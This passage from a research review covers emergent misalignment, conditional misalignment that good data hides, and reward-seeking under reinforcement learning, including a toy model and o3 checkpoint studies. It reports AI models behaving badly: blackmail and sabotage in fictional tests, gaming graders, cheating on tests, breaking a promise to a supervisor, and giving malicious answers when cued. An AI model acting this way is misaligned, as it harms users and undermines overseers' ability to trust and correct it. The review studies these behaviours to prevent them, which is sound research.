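Their results also complicate Soligo and colleagues' finding that models trained on different data converge on a single internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was only −0.04, and removing the code direction from the medically trained model even made it more misaligned. A broad concept of bad advice would explain these results better than a single concept of evil.

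In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a request from the kind of help requested. They made 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), then trained a model on the bad answers in each. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others but was less likely to write bad critiques. Training on bad advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

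Some questions also leave more room for misconduct than others. A question about a risky investment gives a model many more chances to be both coherent and malicious than a request to summarize a passage about mathematics. Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on questions that a separate model had rated as leaving more room. A test of open-ended requests for advice could therefore exaggerate how far the bad conduct has spread.

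Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs. But Paulo and colleagues found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including models with around a billion parameters. Small models may have trouble generalizing from insecure code to bad conduct in general, and less trouble with bad advice because it is much more closely related to such conduct.

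Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last test before they became significantly misaligned, so stopping early could keep most of the skill without significant misalignment. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this point came at step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 of the 5,400 examples. The later steps added both new examples and more training, so the result doesn't show which of the two spread the misalignment.

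*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the prediction error on the training data fell, which seems to conflict with the finding that training can be stopped at a safe point. But both findings could be right, because a model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still reduce its error by becoming more confident. Early stopping may also leave some hidden misalignment. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

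### Adding good examples

A developer could try to contain the damage by adding examples of good conduct. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by training it further on only 200 good examples. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero. Repairing a model therefore seemed to require less closely matched examples than spreading good or bad conduct to a particular task.

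Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that good examples can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, the model seemed fine even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when told to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, it often gave malicious answers to the same questions. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not completely remove this effect either.

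In a second experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1 showed a similar weakness after training on the educational control dataset from the original study, becoming misaligned when a question contained cues from the training requests.

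Each mixture rules out "behave badly everywhere", but it leaves "behave badly when the prompt looks like this". The good examples provide contrast, and the cue is a surface feature that separates them from the bad ones. *ContextLift* (2026) found the same effect after mixing general safety examples into bad advice. One sentence that referred to the field of the bad advice was enough to bring much of the misalignment back:

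| Training data | Misaligned without a cue | Misaligned with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | under 0.4% | 22% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | under 0.4% | 25% |
| Bad security advice and safety examples | 2–6% | 19% |
| Bad legal advice and safety examples | 2–6% | 42% |
| Bad medical advice and safety examples | 2–6% | 58% |

Using the same safety examples twice did not help, because the copies add no new contexts. *ContextLift* instead puts contexts from the fine-tuning data into the safety examples, so that the context no longer predicts bad conduct. The model then still gave bad advice on more than 90% of questions like those it had trained on, but stopped doing so on questions that resembled them only in context.

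Studies still disagree about whether mixing in good data prevents misalignment even on ordinary questions. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined the disagreement using Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and attributed much of it to how misalignment was tested. The standard questions are short, and making them longer substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. No single property of the good data explained the conflicting results. The models' internal activity on the good data helped predict whether the data would prevent misalignment, and rewriting the data to produce the right kind of activity made it more effective.

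The length of training examples can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers removed a superficial difference in the training data, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad conduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies this as a difference in length and notes that it came from good answers the *Mirage* team had generated itself, so it doesn't undermine the earlier datasets.

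*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight kinds of misconduct and shows that models with the same score on the standard eight questions can misbehave in different ways, which even an accurate rate leaves out.

### Rewarding good conduct

If bad conduct can spread from one field to others, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model combined them into realistic conversations where behaving well was difficult, each with its own criteria for scoring a response. In one, the assistant had cited a medical study that the user couldn't find, and a good response had to withdraw the claim plainly.

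These conversations replaced 5% of the data in otherwise standard reinforcement learning. The baseline model trained with the same amount of computation but only on the standard data. The model trained on the conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered things like deception, cheating on tasks and the quality of health advice. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

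Two further runs tested whether the gains came from overlap between the training domains and the evaluations. A model trained without the health and science conversations still improved on health evaluations. Another model, trained on good conduct only in health conversations, did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

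Diverse situations alone did not teach the traits, and the choice of reward was also essential. When the researchers kept the conversations from all 12 domains but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven under the original reward.

More frequent refusals explain only part of the gains. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the baseline. But when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

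These runs don't show how much the variety of domains helped. The health-only model gained an average of 11.3 points on its 19 evaluations, but that can't be compared directly with the 9.1-point gain on the full 53. To measure the effect of variety, researchers would have to train models on one, three and twelve domains, with the same total number of conversations, and give them all the same tests. Health conversations also made up only 5% of the health-only model's training, and the other 95% was the same as the baseline's.

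Outsiders would find the experiment hard to repeat. The main text gives the amount of trait data as a share of training, not as a number of conversations, and doesn't name the starting model. Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see if the good conduct would last. On a general test of misalignment, a model with the beneficial training lost 0.08 points, compared with 0.36 for a model without it. But the second model had received no reinforcement learning at this stage, so the standard part of the first model's training could account for some or all of the difference.

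### Examples with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to teach good conduct by explaining it. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely matched the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well, but the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

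The researchers then generated new responses under extra instructions to consider matters such as honesty and established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice in every example, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) reduced it to about 1%.

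A quite different dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the tests the assistant itself faced the dilemma and could act. The model trained on this dataset also behaved better on a broader set of tests than the models trained on scenarios close to the original tests.

The quality of the answers mattered most. To make the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions raised it to only 2%, which was within the margin of error.

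An explanation can help a learner identify which feature of an example matters, as when children learned from "not the blue one" that "chromium" was a color. If an example shows an assistant merely declining to blackmail someone, the model might learn to avoid blackmail, to ignore compromising emails or to do nothing in similar stories. Giving honesty or respect for other people as the reason makes some of these lessons less likely. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, though, because the rewritten answers probably also differed in tone, detail and quality of judgment.

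Kutasov and colleagues tested diversity more directly during reinforcement learning. They took conversations in which users made harmful requests and added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions, without changing the requests. Although the tools were of no use for the tasks, mixing these versions into training led to a small but significant improvement on tests where the model could use tools. The model had presumably learned not to behave differently just because tools were available.

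### Pretrained concepts as a substitute for variety

The small networks and game agents could only learn what their examples had in common by training on enough of them. A pretrained language model may already have a concept that covers the examples, so a few can be enough to select it. This would explain how health conversations could make a model more honest about programming, and how 295 pieces of bad career advice could affect its answers on other subjects.

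Fine-tuning on examples of conduct works only if the examples select the concept the developer wants. If a model initially assigns "behave badly" 1,000 times the probability of "write insecure code but otherwise behave well", then 6,000 examples that fit both equally leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. More varied coding tasks don't change this, because insecure code still fits both goals. A developer needs examples where the two goals call for different conduct, or a penalty like Soligo and colleagues' that preserves the model's conduct elsewhere.

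A model can also fail to apply a concept it has learned in the situations where the developer needs it. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. Nearly all of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chat. When the tests involved tools and a dramatic situation, they believe, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story. In one test, misconduct was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

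The researchers supported this explanation by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fiction in which AIs behaved well. None of this material was specifically about blackmail, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The model still resorted to blackmail in some cases, so the new stories had only partly replaced what it expected of an AI in that position.

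## Training across many environments and the learning of reward-seeking

When a learner picks up the wrong feature shared by its training examples, the usual remedy is to vary that feature. Game agents learned to look for the coin after it was moved in a few levels, and small transformers stopped memorizing their tasks once they were trained on enough different ones. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on coding problems, mathematics, work with software tools and many other tasks. In all of these tasks, the model is meant to do what the user asked, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores every attempt. The model could therefore learn to do what users ask or to seek high scores.

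A model that knows about graders from its pretraining can learn reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that instead of pursuing the task itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

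### Why moving the coin doesn't work here

In CoinRun, the levels with a moved coin helped because an agent that ran past the coin lost its reward. Developers can't easily build the equivalent for reward-seeking. If a developer wants a program that works in general but the grader checks it on ten test cases, a program that handles only those ten will pass. This task separates the developer's goal from reward-seeking, but it rewards a model for writing its program to fit the tests.

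If the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal earn the same reward. If it rewards something else, the reward-seeker earns more. Friedl and colleagues proved a similar result for labels with predictable mistakes. A graded task can count against reward-seeking only if the model guesses wrongly about the grader, or if training penalizes the time spent guessing.

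Better graders remove the advantage of reward-seeking but don't penalize it. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough to eliminate reward-seeking. Good results on tests of conduct don't rule it out, since a model may behave well because it expects a grader to score the test. OpenAI's training in beneficial traits also scored the model's responses, so its broad gains could in principle reflect either the traits themselves or reward-seeking.

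Still, a model need not become a reward-seeker. It could learn to earn high reward without representing a grader, and in the extreme case it could memorize a good action for every situation in training.

### Two routes to the same reward

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, presents a toy model of when reward-seeking should win. On each attempt, the learner either reasons about the grader and acts on its conclusion, or does the task directly with skills it has learned for that environment. Four kinds of quantity decide what happens:

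- the propensity p, which is the share of attempts that take the reward-seeking route
- the skill of each route, meaning the average reward it earns, written here as x for reward-seeking and y for the direct route
- how fast training changes the propensity and each of the two skills, which the essay calls their learnabilities
- transfer, which is how much a change in one environment carries over to the others

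The average reward is px + (1 − p)y. In a single environment, the simplest equations that fit this description are

change in log odds of p = a · p(1 − p)(x − y)

change in log odds of x = b · p · x(1 − x)

change in log odds of y = c · (1 − p) · y(1 − y)

where a, b and c are the learnabilities. The first equation makes reward-seeking more common as long as it earns more than the direct route. The other two make each skill improve in proportion to how often the learner uses that route. Both skills can eventually reach the maximum, so a perfect score is possible with or without reward-seeking.

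Reward-seeking can win in one environment because it starts out more effective and the direct skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves much faster.

Adding environments changes how fast a model learns reward-seeking and direct skills. If a change learned in one environment carries over to each of the others with strength t, then training on N similar environments multiplies the speed of that change by 1 + (N − 1)t. Reasoning about graders might carry over well, because a model that has learned to look for hidden tests in one programming task can look for them in the next, while a trick for one puzzle carries over poorly. If so, adding environments would speed up the learning of reward-seeking more than that of direct skills.

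### Why a rare habit needs more environments

Training can reinforce reward-seeking only on attempts where it occurs. If it occurs in one attempt in a thousand, the model's tendency to seek reward grows very slowly at first, while the model practices the direct skill on the other 999. Once the direct skill is nearly perfect, reward-seeking has little advantage over it, so training does little to strengthen reward-seeking further. Transfer from other environments can make up for the slow start, but the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more transfer is needed.

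The equations above give an idea of the numbers. Suppose that:

- reward-seeking always earns full reward, and the direct route starts at 10% of it
- a and c are equal
- changes in propensity carry over to each other environment at a tenth of their strength, and direct skills don't carry over at all

The table shows how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to make up half of all attempts by the time the average reward reaches 99% of the maximum.

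| Initial propensity for reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | about 60 |
| 0.1% | about 660 |
| 0.01% | about 6,600 |

At frequencies of 1% and below, a habit that is ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* calls the required number of environments the critical diversity and finds a similar pattern, which is a nearly straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

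The result depends heavily on how well learning in one environment carries over to others. If direct skills carried over half as well as the propensity to seek reward, extra environments could never speed up reward-seeking by more than twice as much as they sped up direct skills. A reward-seeking propensity that started at 1% would then be below 2% when the average reward reached 99%, regardless of the number of environments. If everything carried over equally well, adding similar environments would make training faster without changing whether reward-seeking or direct skills came to dominate.

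The essay also describes simulations in which environments differed in their starting skills and in how easily skills could be learned, and transfer between two environments depended on how similar they were. Reward-seeking again increased with diversity, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

A model's initial propensity depends on its earlier training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward only evaluates the motivations a model explores, which makes the starting point a natural place to intervene. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that removing a model's knowledge of specific training environments would probably make it less inclined to seek a score in them.

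But Puria is wary of removing general knowledge about graders. Current models tend to follow automated graders very literally, and this habit may be partly confined to work that looks automatically graded. A model that could no longer recognize such work might keep the habit and apply it to people's requests too. Puria considers this outcome possible, but not the most likely.

### What the toy model leaves out

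*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its toy model too seriously. The toy model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up the transfer from different environments. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a learner that reasons about the grader. This is unrealistic, since knowing that a grader runs hidden tests does little to help a model that can't write the program.

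The author expects that reward-seeking would win more easily if direct skills also helped the reward-seeking route but reward-seeking didn't help direct skills. One reader objects that the toy model leaves out the difficulty of learning. If reward-seeking relies on direct skills in every environment anyway, it might be easier to keep improving those skills than to learn an extra one. Both could be right in different cases, depending on how much reward is left to gain once the model can do the task.

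The same reader noticed that other abilities, such as arithmetic, also carry over well across environments, so this doesn't set reward-seeking apart. This is probably the most serious gap in the argument, because "work out what the user wants and do it" also applies in nearly every environment. If the toy model included it as a third route, diversity could favor both general routes over tricks that work in only one environment. Which general route the model learned would then depend largely on how often the graders reward something the user doesn't want.

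When another reader asked whether the essay was really about good and bad outcomes, the author said it was not. A reward-seeker might behave very badly outside training, or perfectly well if it considers what a good grader would reward there.

### Traits that rise along with the reward

The toy model follows one habit and assumes how training changes it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact expression for how any trait changes in a training step. Each pair of a prompt and an answer gets a score s for how much of the trait it shows. Let ω be the pair's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The average trait level T then changes by

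ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive when training makes answers with the trait more likely. The second term measures how the score of the same answer changes between versions of the model. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, but it is zero for traits visible in the answer itself, such as flattery, because their score doesn't depend on which version wrote the answer.

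For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely and all others 0.875 times as likely. The share that mention the grader rises to 30%, a change of 0.1, which equals the covariance. The equation holds whether the grader rewarded those answers for mentioning it or for some other quality they happened to have. Soubki and colleagues call the trait a hitchhiker in the second case.

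Biologists know this formula as the Price equation, which describes how traits change under natural selection. Soubki and colleagues first checked it on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when the correlation was negative. If no answer had the trait to begin with, training could not produce it.

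They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90% across training runs, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The trait they measured was sycophancy, defined as how much a wrong hint drew the model towards the answer it suggested. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

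The equation is true by definition, so this agreement mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. Calculating ω also requires the model's probabilities after the step, so the equation describes a change that has already happened. Predicting a change requires a theory of which answers training will make more likely. The toy model provides one for reward-seeking, since p(1 − p)(x − y) in its first equation is the covariance between reward-seeking and reward.

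Teun van der Weij and six colleagues introduced a related framework, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait instead of its symptoms. The researchers verified it on several models and reinforcement learning methods.

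More varied training could favor strategies that work across environments, even if the total number of attempts stays the same. A million attempts spread over 10 environments give 100,000 attempts at each, which is plenty of practice for a trick that works in only one of them. Spread over 10,000 environments, they give 100 attempts at each. A strategy that works everywhere can draw on all million attempts in both cases. But so can doing what the user wants, so this argument doesn't explain why diversity would favor reward-seeking instead.

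### What changed during the training of o3

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking comes from checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 that OpenAI took during a run that trained capabilities but included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues studied how much each checkpoint's behavior depended on what it believed its grader rewarded.

They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about the grader. Describing the grader in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognize a test and choose the answer it thought the real evaluator wanted.

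In one case, the grader and users disagreed about whether programs should use list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, or ordinary loops. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the two rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

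The opposing preference matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model might have used more comprehensions after reading so much about them, or because it inferred that users would like them too. Here both copies read about comprehensions, and serving the user would mean avoiding what the grader rewards.

The researchers also varied which two parties disagreed, choosing from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over three coding-style questions and 14 evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the grader was not involved, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become better at learning from documents or more obedient to authorities in general. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

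To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the party it was trained to please. Another version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

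A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

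In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it may have already assumed this about graders. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

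Reward-seeking rose during this one training run, but these results don't show that the diversity of the tasks caused the rise. The late checkpoints had also received more training in total and become more capable. Any of these changes could have made reward-seeking more common, and the experiment did not vary them separately.

### An attempt with Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect as a project for a course. The project used Olmo 3, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a grader can check the answers automatically. The effect did not appear.

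The two runs may have differed in ways relevant to the toy model. Olmo 3 may have started with a lower propensity to reason about graders, trained in fewer kinds of environment, or had graders that were harder to exploit. It may also have had too little reinforcement learning for a small tendency to grow. The invented documents might have changed Olmo's beliefs less than o3's, in which case the measurement could have missed a real effect. Running the same test on a copy of Olmo trained to please its grader would help rule this out, as it did for gpt-oss-120b.

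The toy model can explain both results if o3 was above the critical diversity and Olmo 3 was below it, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to check this, so the fit is weak support for the toy model. The Olmo 3 result does count against the simpler idea that reinforcement learning with an automatic grader always makes a model a reward-seeker.

### How to test whether diversity is the cause

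*Physics of RL* proposes starting with language models small enough to study closely. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the grader gives an advantage, and fine-tune the models to sometimes reason this way from the start. Training on each environment separately would show how fast each skill improves and how well it carries over. They could then train on larger and larger groups of environments. If the toy model is right, the more environments they use, the less initial encouragement reward-seeking will need to take over.

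To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would have to keep the total number of attempts the same. For example, they could spread 100,000 attempts over 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, starting from the same checkpoint and repeating each run several times. The average difficulty of the environments would need to be the same in every group. Researchers could then use contrastive documents to measure the grader gap on tasks that were not in any of the runs, with the other pairs of parties as controls.

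The share of flawed graders would also have to stay the same, because a larger collection could otherwise contain more of them. A second set of runs could use the same tasks with graders that reward only what the user wants. If the gap grew with diversity in both sets, sharing a grader would be enough to make reward-seeking spread. If it grew only with flawed graders, fixing them would matter more than limiting the variety of tasks. If diversity didn't change the gap in either set but longer training increased it, the rise in o3 would more likely have come from the amount of training.
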